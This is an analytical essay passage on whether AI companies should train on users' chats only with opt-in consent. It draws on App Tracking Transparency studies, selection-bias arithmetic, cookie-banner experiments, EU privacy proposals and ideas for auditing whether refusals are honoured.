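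The effect size in the table is the change divided by the outcome's usual spread. Cheyre and colleagues treat anything below 0.3 as economically trivial.

| Outcome | Change at Apple relative to Google | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| New apps per month | About 16% fewer | −0.380 |
| Apps leaving per month | About 7% more | 0.299 |
| Share of apps updated in a month | 0.7 points lower (average 6.8%) | −0.036 |
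| Share of apps with no new rating in a month | 3.1 points higher (average 89.4%) | 0.174 |
| Average new rating, out of five | 0.03 higher (average 3.9) | 0.034 |

The fall in new apps is the only effect above the threshold. Developers launched far fewer apps just after the change but returned to normal within weeks, as if they had paused to adapt. The rise in departures only just counts as trivial, and the threshold is generous. Updates fell by a tenth of their usual rate, but the fall looks tiny by this measure because most apps get no update in most months.

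So the results support "little harm" better than "no harm". Cheyre and colleagues also had no data on profits or advertising revenue. Keeping an app in the store costs very little, so a developer whose income has halved may well leave it there.

Free apps could also have survived by charging. The economist Reinhold Kesler followed about 584,000 Apple apps and 901,000 Google apps from February to December 2021. According to PPC Land, he estimates in his July 2026 revision that ATT raised the share of Apple apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points (about 7 apps in 10,000) and the share with in-app purchases by 0.104 points (about 10 in 10,000). The estimates leave out apps available in both stores, whose developers could offset losses on one with income from the other. The in-app purchase estimate is less reliable because the two stores were already diverging before the change.

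Among the apps that survived, the paid share rose from 10.9% to 11.7% in two years, but fell back to 10.4% by 2025. These longer-run data don't support Kesler's earlier summary of his small short-run effects, in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, that ATT was bringing back paid apps.

Kesler thinks developers adapted mainly by collecting more data themselves. Among surviving apps, the share that disclosed collecting data linked to an identified user rose from 10.4% to 24.1% by 2025. Some of that rise may come from apps disclosing collection they already did. Apple began requiring these disclosures in December 2020, and only for new and updated apps, so most apps had none in 2021. But in 2025, apps launched after ATT also disclosed more linked data than older ones, mainly names and email addresses. Newer apps might have disclosed more even without ATT, and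 there is no Google comparison to rule that out.

If Kesler is right, some companies responded to refusals by looking for data that the tracking prompt didn't cover. Feedback buttons are an obvious source of such data for AI companies, and at some of them, using the buttons already overrides a refusal to allow training.

### The advertising income fell

In *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, Kraft and colleagues estimate that American publishers lost about 21% of their ad revenue from Apple users. They compared prices within the same app, using 15.6 million observations from February 2022, and found that advertisers paid 51% more for a trackable impression than for an untrackable one. They then applied that premium to the share of traffic that was trackable before ATT (74%) and after it (17%). If an untrackable impression costs 1, the average price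 falls from 1.38 to 1.09.

Across the 19 countries, the average loss was 15%, ranging from 5% in Romania to 26% in Brazil. In the United States, the loss was equivalent to $15.1 billion a year.

Nobody observed this loss directly. The calculation assumes that the two prices stay the same while most of the traffic moves from one to the other. Publishers lost less than 21% if advertisers, with fewer trackable people to bid for, paid more for the rest, and more than 21% if advertisers took their money elsewhere. People who agree to tracking may also be better customers for other reasons. In earlier studies of web cookies, which Kraft and colleagues review, estimates of the revenue lost without tracking range from 4% to 52%.

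They also estimated Meta's loss at $9.5 billion, very close to Meta's own forecast. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the price premium comes from auctions for space in other companies' apps, and Meta mostly sells space in its own. Meta earned $114.9 billion from advertising in 2021. Its total revenue fell 1% in 2022, according to its results, but its advertising revenue reached $196.2 billion in 2025 (Meta, 2026). ATT may still have cost Meta money, since nobody knows what it would have earned otherwise, but the company evidently found ways to do without much of the data.

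Levy's prediction about small businesses has held up better than the one about apps. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* reports that people clicked 37% less often on the Meta ads that ATT affected most. Online shops that had depended heavily on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to shops that hadn't, and smaller shops bore most of the loss. Because the paper compares firms with each other, some of the lost sales probably went to competitors.

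### What a conversation adds to web text

Text from the web teaches a model how people write, but it contains much less about what people ask a chatbot, how they phrase their questions when they are in a hurry, and what they do when the answer is wrong.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Meta, used a language model to sort the users' messages in over a million WildChat conversations. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% were new requests, and only 1% were praise. Another 27% were second attempts in which the user said what was missing or wrong in the model's previous answer, and after the fifth message that share was 83%.

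A developer can train on that criticism without paying anyone to label it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe one way. Suppose someone asks for a plain yes or no, the chatbot adds an explanation, and the user complains. The method looks up how likely the model was to produce each token of its original answer, then how likely it would have been had it already read the complaint. The score for each token is

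A = log(probability after the complaint ÷ probability before it)

If the probability of the explanation's first word drops from 0.6 to 0.06, the word's score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to write it next time. The "yes" keeps roughly its old probability, so training barely changes it.

Researchers trained four small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost about one point on hard prompts, which are mostly maths and coding. These are modest gains on models far behind the frontier, and we can't tell from them how much a leading company gets from its users' chats.

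User feedback is also "noisy as a learning signal", as the subtitle of *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts it, and Jin and colleagues had to filter out low-quality data to benefit from it.

### How many people would be left

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. Under ATT, 18% of American ad traffic was trackable. If the same share of OpenAI's users agreed to chat training, about 215 million people would take part. If each had one conversation a week, they would produce 14,000 conversations, the number in that experiment, every 39 seconds, compared with every 7 seconds if everyone took part.

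This is only an illustration. The 18% is a share of ad impressions and includes children and people no app had asked. The 1.2 billion includes accounts that OpenAI already excludes from training, such as business workspaces and people who have switched training off, so the actual loss would be smaller than the gap between the two numbers. The earlier estimates of 25 to 50% for a neutral choice would give 300 to 600 million people, and the 2 to 10% for a hidden setting would give 24 to 120 million.

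Any of these amounts is plenty for common problems, but may not be for rare ones. Suppose a particular dangerous mistake happens once in a million conversations, and people have five conversations a week. OpenAI could find about 6,000 examples a week in everyone's chats, or about 1,100 in the chats of 18% of people. If the mistake happens once in a billion conversations, the numbers are about six and one. Losing four fifths of the data might also leave too little to learn from in languages with few speakers.

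### Who agrees may matter more than how many

Selection bias arises when the people who agree differ from those who don't. Suppose 700 of a chatbot's 1,000 users use it mostly for work, and it fails them 5% of the time. The other 300 use it mostly for personal problems, and it fails them 20% of the time. The true failure rate is 9.5%. If 40% of the first group agree to chat training but only 10% of the second, who have more to hide, the company gets data from 280 work users and 30 personal ones. It then measures a failure rate of 6.5%. The company will overestimate how well the chatbot works and spend too little effort on the people the chatbot serves worst.

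With a million times as many users, the company would still measure a failure rate of 6.5%. The error equals the covariance between agreeing and failing, divided by the share who agree, so it doesn't depend on the number of users. An opt-out has the same problem on a smaller scale. If 10% of the work users and 40% of the others switch training off, the company measures 8.3%.

A standard correction is to count each consenting personal user four times, since work users were four times as likely to agree. In the example, this restores the 9.5% figure exactly. It works only if the company knows the true size of each group and the people who agree resemble the rest of their group. If the 30 personal users who agreed had milder problems than the others, and the chatbot failed them 12% of the time, the corrected figure would still be too low, at 7.1%.

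It is unclear whether people who share their chats differ from people who don't. The 767 people in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* had all shared their ChatGPT histories, and the 425 who then gave the researchers a second set of records had used ChatGPT almost exactly as much as the 342 who didn't. But all 767 had agreed to share once, so the comparison doesn't cover people who refuse at the start. Among the Character.AI users in *The Rise of AI Companions*, those who had used the service longer were more likely to donate their logs, and the researchers had to adjust their results for this.

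Researchers who work with consented or public chats worry a good deal about selection bias. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names selection as its central limitation and doesn't use the data to estimate how many people discuss politics with chatbots. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that WildChat overrepresents heavy users, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 300 of WildChat's 2.6 million users account for 2.6% of its conversations. *ShareChat* (2025) points out that people who publish chats through a share link probably pick the ones they consider suitable or valuable.

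Even a record of every chat would be an imperfect benchmark, because it would leave out people who don't use chatbots. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) found that fewer than 5% of the people it recruited online had never used one, compared with 66% of Americans at the time.

### People act differently when they know

Being asked can also change what people do. For *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five original experiments with the ultimatum game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU. The proposals for splitting the money came from other people or from an AI. Some participants learned beforehand that their choices would train an AI to make proposals, and others did not.

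Players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the trained AI. They kept doing so when they returned to play again and learned that nobody would use their choices for training. Treiman and her colleagues conclude that the training had created a habit. They didn't ask players for their reasons, and Kool has said that the players may have followed their natural dislike of unfair offers instead of thinking about the AI's future.

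Chatbot users who know about training might likewise explain their complaints more fully, as Jin and colleagues expect, or avoid embarrassing subjects. Some might try to teach the model their politics. The effect may be weaker than in the game, where participants learned about the training just before they played. A chatbot user might have agreed months ago without reading the explanation, which most people in the team's 2026 experiment also skipped.

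People's conversations are most natural when they don't realise that a company is learning from them, so an opt-out that few people notice supplies plenty of natural data. But a company can hardly defend an opt-out by saying that it keeps people unaware.

### The case for an opt-out

A better argument is that an opt-in encourages free-riding. Suppose one person's chats make a chatbot worth a billionth of a dollar more to each of its 1.2 billion users, and sharing them bothers that person as much as losing 50 cents. Sharing would benefit users by $1.20 in total, but the person gains almost nothing and declines. If everyone reasons this way, the chatbot is worse for all of them. Including people by default avoids this, and those who mind strongly can still opt out.

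The argument depends on the cost being only 50 cents. For someone who has written about an illness or an affair, it might be $50, and an opt-out system includes them unless they find the switch. AI companies also don't apply the argument to business customers, although chats from hospitals and law firms would presumably improve the models for everyone too.

Payment is another answer to free-riding. *Bowling with ChatGPT* draws on 138,231 conversations from 300 users, who were paid $5 each for their ChatGPT histories, or about one cent per conversation. At $5 each, a company could pay a million people for $5 million, and choose them to match its users. The sample would still include only people willing to sell their chats, and they might want more from a company that trains models than from university researchers who promise to delete the data.

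Anthropic built competitive models while it still asked users to opt in, so their conversations can't have been indispensable. But it later dropped the opt-in and lost some goodwill by doing so, so it must have thought the data was quite valuable.

The safety argument is harder to answer. Anthropic said in 2025 that it wanted more chats partly to detect harmful content more accurately. People who use a chatbot to plan fraud are unlikely to opt in. An opt-in rule could keep the existing exception for conversations that safety filters flag, but a developer can't learn from flagged chats what its filters missed. To find that out, it needs a sample of unflagged chats, including some from people who would decline.

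An opt-in would probably also hurt small developers more than large ones, much as ATT hurt small advertisers. If a mistake happens once in a million conversations, a company with five million users who each have five conversations a week would see it about 25 times a week with everyone's chats. With 18% of those chats, it would see the mistake four or five times a week, while OpenAI would still have its 1,100 examples.

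## Can a better request fix this, or are limits on use needed?

A better request would make it easier to refuse chat training and explain more clearly what the company does with the conversations. But it would leave many people unsure what they had agreed to, and it couldn't undo training that has already happened. Limits on what companies may do with everyone's chats deal with those problems better, though they would also restrict people who would gladly share more. Either approach needs outside enforcement, because only the AI companies can now see whether they honour a refusal.

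### Five ways to improve the request

The table sets five proposals against the five tests of consent.

| Proposal | Helps with | Leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral active choice | Freedom to refuse | Disclosure, understanding, specificity, withdrawal |
| Wording fixed by an outsider | Disclosure and, to some extent, understanding | Freedom to refuse, specificity, withdrawal |
| Permission for each conversation | Specificity | Disclosure, understanding, withdrawal |
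| A yes that expires unless renewed | Withdrawal, for future chats only | Disclosure, understanding, freedom to refuse, most of specificity |
| A signal from the browser or device | Freedom to refuse; withdrawal, for future chats only | Disclosure, understanding, specificity |

Cookie banners give the best evidence on neutrally presented choices. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (*Designing Consent*, 2025) ran a field experiment that randomly varied the banners people saw. Without manipulative design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. When an option took extra clicks to reach, they tended to pick whatever was easier. Many closed the banner without choosing, so the default applied, and a survey found considerable confusion about what the default was. A request to train AI on chats should therefore stay on the screen until the person answers it, as the ATT prompt does.

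Farronato and colleagues also estimated which consent rule leaves people best off. Among rules that ask site by site, the best one showed every option clearly and treated closing the banner as consent. That may suit cookies, which most people accepted anyway, but it suits chat training badly because mistaken consent is much harder to reverse.

Someone other than the AI company could write the question, as Apple did for ATT. A regulator would probably be a better choice than a platform owner. Google and Microsoft make browsers and operating systems as well as chatbots, so either would be writing the question for its own competitors, which is the conflict of interest that led to Apple's commitments in Germany. An outsider could make every company mention human review and the limits of deletion. People would still have to read the text, and someone would have to revise it as training methods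 changed.

### Asking about each conversation, or asking again

People asked at the end of a conversation whether to share it know what is in it, unlike people who agree in advance to share a year of chats. But someone who starts ten chats a week would see more than 500 requests a year, and most people would soon tap whatever cleared the screen.

A company could ask for consent only when a conversation looks sensitive. The warning panel that Nezhad and colleagues tested on students works roughly like this, opening beside the chat without blocking it. But the software must first recognise sensitive details, and theirs was designed to ignore health and financial information.

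A simpler design is a separate button labeled "Share this conversation for training". Feedback buttons nearly do this already, but at some companies a thumbs-up shares the whole conversation without telling the user. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, recommends that feedback should never override a refusal. With a separate button, users would consent to sharing a specific conversation, though the same small group of enthusiasts would probably press it each time.

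Repeat requests can work for or against the user, depending on whom the company asks. If it asks only those who refused, the opt-in rate can rise without anyone learning anything. EU governments want websites to wait at least four months after a refused cookie request before asking again. Suppose a chatbot company followed the same timetable and 35% of users agreed at first. If each request changed the minds of 5.7% of those still refusing, the share the *Daily Mail*'s publisher achieved with tracking, the opt-in rate would reach about 45% within a year. If the company asked once a year, reaching that rate would take three years.

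Asking people again after they have agreed does more to protect consent. Consent could expire after a year unless the person renewed it. Someone who agreed while using the chatbot for recipes could then reconsider after a divorce, when their chats might be more personal. Companies would dislike this because they would lose new chats from anyone who ignored the reminder. Expiry also wouldn't undo any training already done on a person's earlier chats.

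### A signal from the browser or device

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to let people answer consent requests once, through their browser. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, refusing would take one click, and websites would have to wait six months before asking again. Within two years of the law's entry into force, people would also be able to give or refuse consent through automatic signals, although media companies would not have to accept them.

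The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, removed the signals from its draft on 18 June 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). The 19 groups asking for their return include consumer and digital rights organisations. noyb's *Open Letter* (2026) blames the removal on lobbying led by Google, which had argued that the signals could have a "potentially catastrophic effect" on the experience of using the web. The Council's final position, agreed on 21 October, keeps only the wait before sites can ask again, shortened to four months (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, so the signals could still return.

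One such signal, Global Privacy Control, is already in use in the United States. It tells each website that the user doesn't want it to sell or share their data, and several states require companies to obey it. Zimmeck, who founded the project, writes in *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?* that at least 385,000 websites have implemented it and that California will require browsers to offer it from 2027. Zimmeck concedes that the signal can express refusal but not consent. A European alternative, Advanced Data Protection Control, lets people agree to particular purposes and companies, which would go some way towards making consent specific.

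People can use the iPhone's device-wide switch only to refuse tracking. A year after ATT arrived, nearly half of the American adults in Kraft and colleagues' data had used it or its predecessor, so people evidently use such a switch once they know about it.

A browser signal would help less with chat training, though. Farronato and colleagues found that a single browser-level choice would benefit people much more than the best possible banner, because it saves them from deciding site by site. But someone who visits hundreds of websites may use only two chatbots, so a single choice would save them few decisions about chat training. A signal from a laptop's browser also wouldn't cover the same person's chats in a phone app unless the company applied it to the whole account.

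According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's position would let companies develop AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. A signal that refuses consent would have no effect on a company that doesn't ask for it. The signal would stop chat training only if the law explicitly treated it as an objection.

### The case against relying on consent

None of the five proposals does much to improve people's understanding, and Daniel Solove, an American privacy lawyer, thinks nothing will. In a 2013 article he used the term "privacy self-management" for the legal approach of giving people rights over their data and leaving them to protect themselves. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) argues that opt-outs and opt-ins both fail. Failing to opt out doesn't show what people want. Opt-ins are better, but people can't assess the risks, and thousands of organisations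 ask them to. People don't read long notices, and short ones leave out what matters. On the TeachPrivacy blog, Solove writes that after studying privacy for 25 years he still doesn't know enough to choose well, because he would have to question a company's engineers and review its algorithms and training data, among other things.

The complaint that people face too many consent requests is weak for chat training, since few people use more than a handful of chatbots. The complaint that people can't know what they are agreeing to is strong, because nobody, including the company, can tell a user how likely a future model is to repeat something they typed.

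Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum raise a different objection in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). If enough people share their data, a company can learn patterns that also apply to those who refuse, so refusing protects people less than they think. Suppose a million users agree to let a company train AI on their chats, and some of them write about the early signs of an illness. A model could learn how such people write and guess the illness from the messages of someone who refused. Similarly, King and colleagues point out that language models can draw inferences about people who have never used one.

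This argument applies more to what companies infer about people than to what people type. Refusing does keep a person's own phone number or story out of the training data, at least when they are the one who types it. The argument is also a reason to ask what companies should be allowed to infer, which no consent screen settles.

Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, and they compare it with consent in medicine. Patients only partly understand the forms they sign, but professional duties and ethical review also protect them. A signature permits a departure from the usual rules but doesn't replace them. Training AI on conversations has no comparable safeguards, at least in the United States, so consent alone has to protect users.

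### What people would lose without consent

If consent is mostly fictional, governments could decide which uses of chats are acceptable and stop asking people. Solove rejects this because it would require extensive government control and override people who want to trade their data for something. The Swiss experiment supports him, because most people who could limit their donation to academic research did so, and a single rule for everyone would have denied them that choice.

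His compromise is to give consent less weight. "Murky consent" would give a company only a limited licence, which regulators could declare invalid. The company would also have four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to avoid thwarting reasonable expectations, to be loyal to the person and to avoid unreasonable risk. For chats, the second duty would probably stop companies from treating a thumbs-up as overriding a user's refusal, and the fourth might require them to remove account numbers before training.

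The threat of invalidating consent works less well for chat training. A regulator can order a company to stop sending someone advertisements, but if it invalidates consent after the company has trained a model, it can only leave the model alone or order its deletion. Regulators will hesitate to order the deletion of a model that hundreds of millions of people use, so the duties would have to take effect before training starts.

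In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) think Solove gives up on consent too early. They propose "demonstrably informed consent", which would require a company to have reliable evidence that people understood the important terms. They argue that this is affordable because companies already test employees' comprehension in online ethics courses, and they report promising results from preliminary experiments.

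A comprehension quiz is the only proposal here that addresses understanding directly. Before accepting consent, an AI company might ask users whether staff can read their chats and whether opting out removes what a model has already learned. Few chatbot users know the answers, so a quiz that admitted only those who did would severely reduce uptake. A quiz that taught people the answers would do better, but it might favor educated and patient users, and people could guess until they passed. Even if users answered every question correctly, their consent wouldn't cover other people they had written about, such as colleagues.

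### Limits that apply whatever people choose

King and colleagues want policymakers to require an opt-in, but not as the only protection. They also recommend that companies filter personal information out of chats and uploaded files by default and not collect children's data by default, and that a federal law restrict how companies collect and use personal data.

Filtering works fairly well against the greatest known risk. Rare strings leaked most in the experiments on memorisation, and software can find many of them, including email addresses and account numbers, by their format. Software is much worse at finding stories that identify people. A paragraph about a headteacher's affair in a small town can identify two people without naming either. King and colleagues also note that removing names doesn't stop a model from inferring personal information from the rest of a chat. A stricter filter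 could drop every conversation about health, but then the chatbot would learn less about the questions on which its mistakes do the most harm.

Excluding minors depends on knowing who they are. Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18, but King and colleagues found that it didn't require people to verify their age when they opened an account. Stricter checks would mean collecting identity documents from adults too. On the iPhone, a parent sets up a child's account, and the operating system doesn't let apps on that device track the child. Chatbot apps could use a similar signal from the phone, but it wouldn't identify a child using a shared computer.

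Short retention limits what staff can read, what hackers can steal and what a court can demand, but it doesn't affect a model that has already learned from the chat. Christakis wants companies to separate retention from training, so that agreeing to one doesn't extend the other. If a company cuts the link between a chat and its author, it protects the author from curious staff but can't find the chat again when the author asks for its removal.

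Bans on secondary uses would stop a company from treating permission to train as permission for something else, such as advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for logged-in adults on its free and Go plans. Ad personalisation is on by default, and it draws on past chats if the chatbot's memory is also on. Apple's rule wouldn't cover this, because OpenAI is using its own data. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) contrasts Apple's definition of tracking with that of the W3C, the organisation that sets web standards. The W3C's definition depends on whether data leaves the context where people produced it. A ban modelled on that definition would apply if a patient's question to a chatbot were used for advertising, even if the same company ran both the chatbot and the ads.

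Christakis combines several of these limits in what he calls Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for subjects such as health. The company wouldn't use these conversations for advertising, and it wouldn't train on them except in narrow safety cases that it defined in advance. It would delete them quickly and keep any memory of them separate from the rest of the chatbot. Staff could open them only in exceptional cases, and the system would log each access.

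The label is also the weak point, because a conversation can turn medical after it starts. Someone who asks for a soup recipe and then brings up their father's illness is still in the ordinary chat, and most people won't stop to switch. The chatbot could offer to move the conversation, but only if it recognised the subject in time. Some people would also want to donate their medical chats to improve the next model's answers, and a company could let them do so one conversation at a time. That would preserve the choice that Solove wants to protect, and someone who carelessly agreed elsewhere in the product wouldn't be sharing their most sensitive conversations.

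### Do companies honour a refusal?

ATT is a useful test because Apple enforced one part of it by engineering and the rest by contract. Kollnig and colleagues collected two versions of 1,759 iPhone apps, one from before iOS 14 and one updated for the new rules, and could run 1,685 of the apps. They ran each app for 30 seconds without touching it and recorded what it sent. The old versions ran on a phone that allowed tracking and the new ones on a phone set to refuse it.

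| | Before | After, with tracking refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the IDFA | 26.0% | 0% |
| Tracking libraries per app (average) | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Tracking domains contacted per app (average) | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

The engineering worked completely, but the other rows show how much of the old tracking system remained. A phone's model, language and network can help to fingerprint it, but developers also use these details to fix crashes, so sending them doesn't prove that an app is tracking anyone.

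The proof comes from nine apps, about 0.5% of the sample. They contained code from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Umeng's servers used details of the phone to give these apps a common identifier for it, which Apple's rules forbid. Kollnig and colleagues told Apple in November 2021, and Apple promised to investigate. When the researchers checked again in February 2022, some apps were still fetching the identifier. Others contacted a new address and encrypted the messages more heavily, so the researchers could no longer read them. A test of about ten apps on iOS 15 and later found nothing, but the researchers couldn't inspect those versions as closely.

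Later evidence, such as Kesler's finding that disclosed data collection rose, suggests that companies are collecting more data openly. But these disclosures are unreliable. Among the apps in the Kollnig study that claimed to collect no data, 80% contained a tracking library and 69% contacted a tracking company's servers at first launch. Since May 2024 Apple has also required developers to declare why they use certain functions that could help to fingerprint a phone, but developers write these declarations themselves.

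### What an outside check would need to see

Kollnig and colleagues could test refusals because data had to leave a phone that they controlled. Nobody can test a chatbot this way. The conversation goes to the company's servers whether the user has agreed to training or not, and the traffic looks the same in both cases. An auditor would have to look inside the company, at records such as these:

- the history of each account's training setting, with times, to establish which chats a refusal covered
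- the identifiers of the conversations in every training dataset, including those for safety filters and for models that score answers
- every exception that let in a chat from someone who had refused, such as feedback or a safety flag
- logs of which staff and contractors opened a chat, and why
- anything the company derived from chats, such as summaries or artificial conversations based on them

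An auditor could match identifiers without reading any conversations. To check that the records were complete, they could open their own accounts, refuse training, type unique phrases and later search the datasets for them. If the company wrongly trained on 1% of refused chats, an auditor who planted 300 chats would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would need to plant about 30,000 to have the same chance of catching an error that affects one refused chat in 10,000. The test works only if the company cannot recognise the auditor's accounts.

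Testing only the finished model would be a far weaker check. Models don't repeat most of what they have learned, and planted strings were almost undetectable after one kind of training, so finding nothing would show very little.

Christakis calls chatbot users' current protections "promise-based" and argues that Sealed Mode would need some form of independent verification. He describes options ranging from voluntary standards to certification by data protection authorities. He also points to systems that replace promises with technical constraints. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, processes AI requests on servers that Apple designed to be unable to keep the data afterwards.

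If an AI company sent conversations from users who refused training to servers of that kind, a refusal would work more like the withheld IDFA than like the ban on fingerprinting. Outsiders would still have to verify the servers, but they wouldn't have to trace every dataset. The company, though, couldn't go back to those conversations to investigate fraud or other abuse that its filters had missed.
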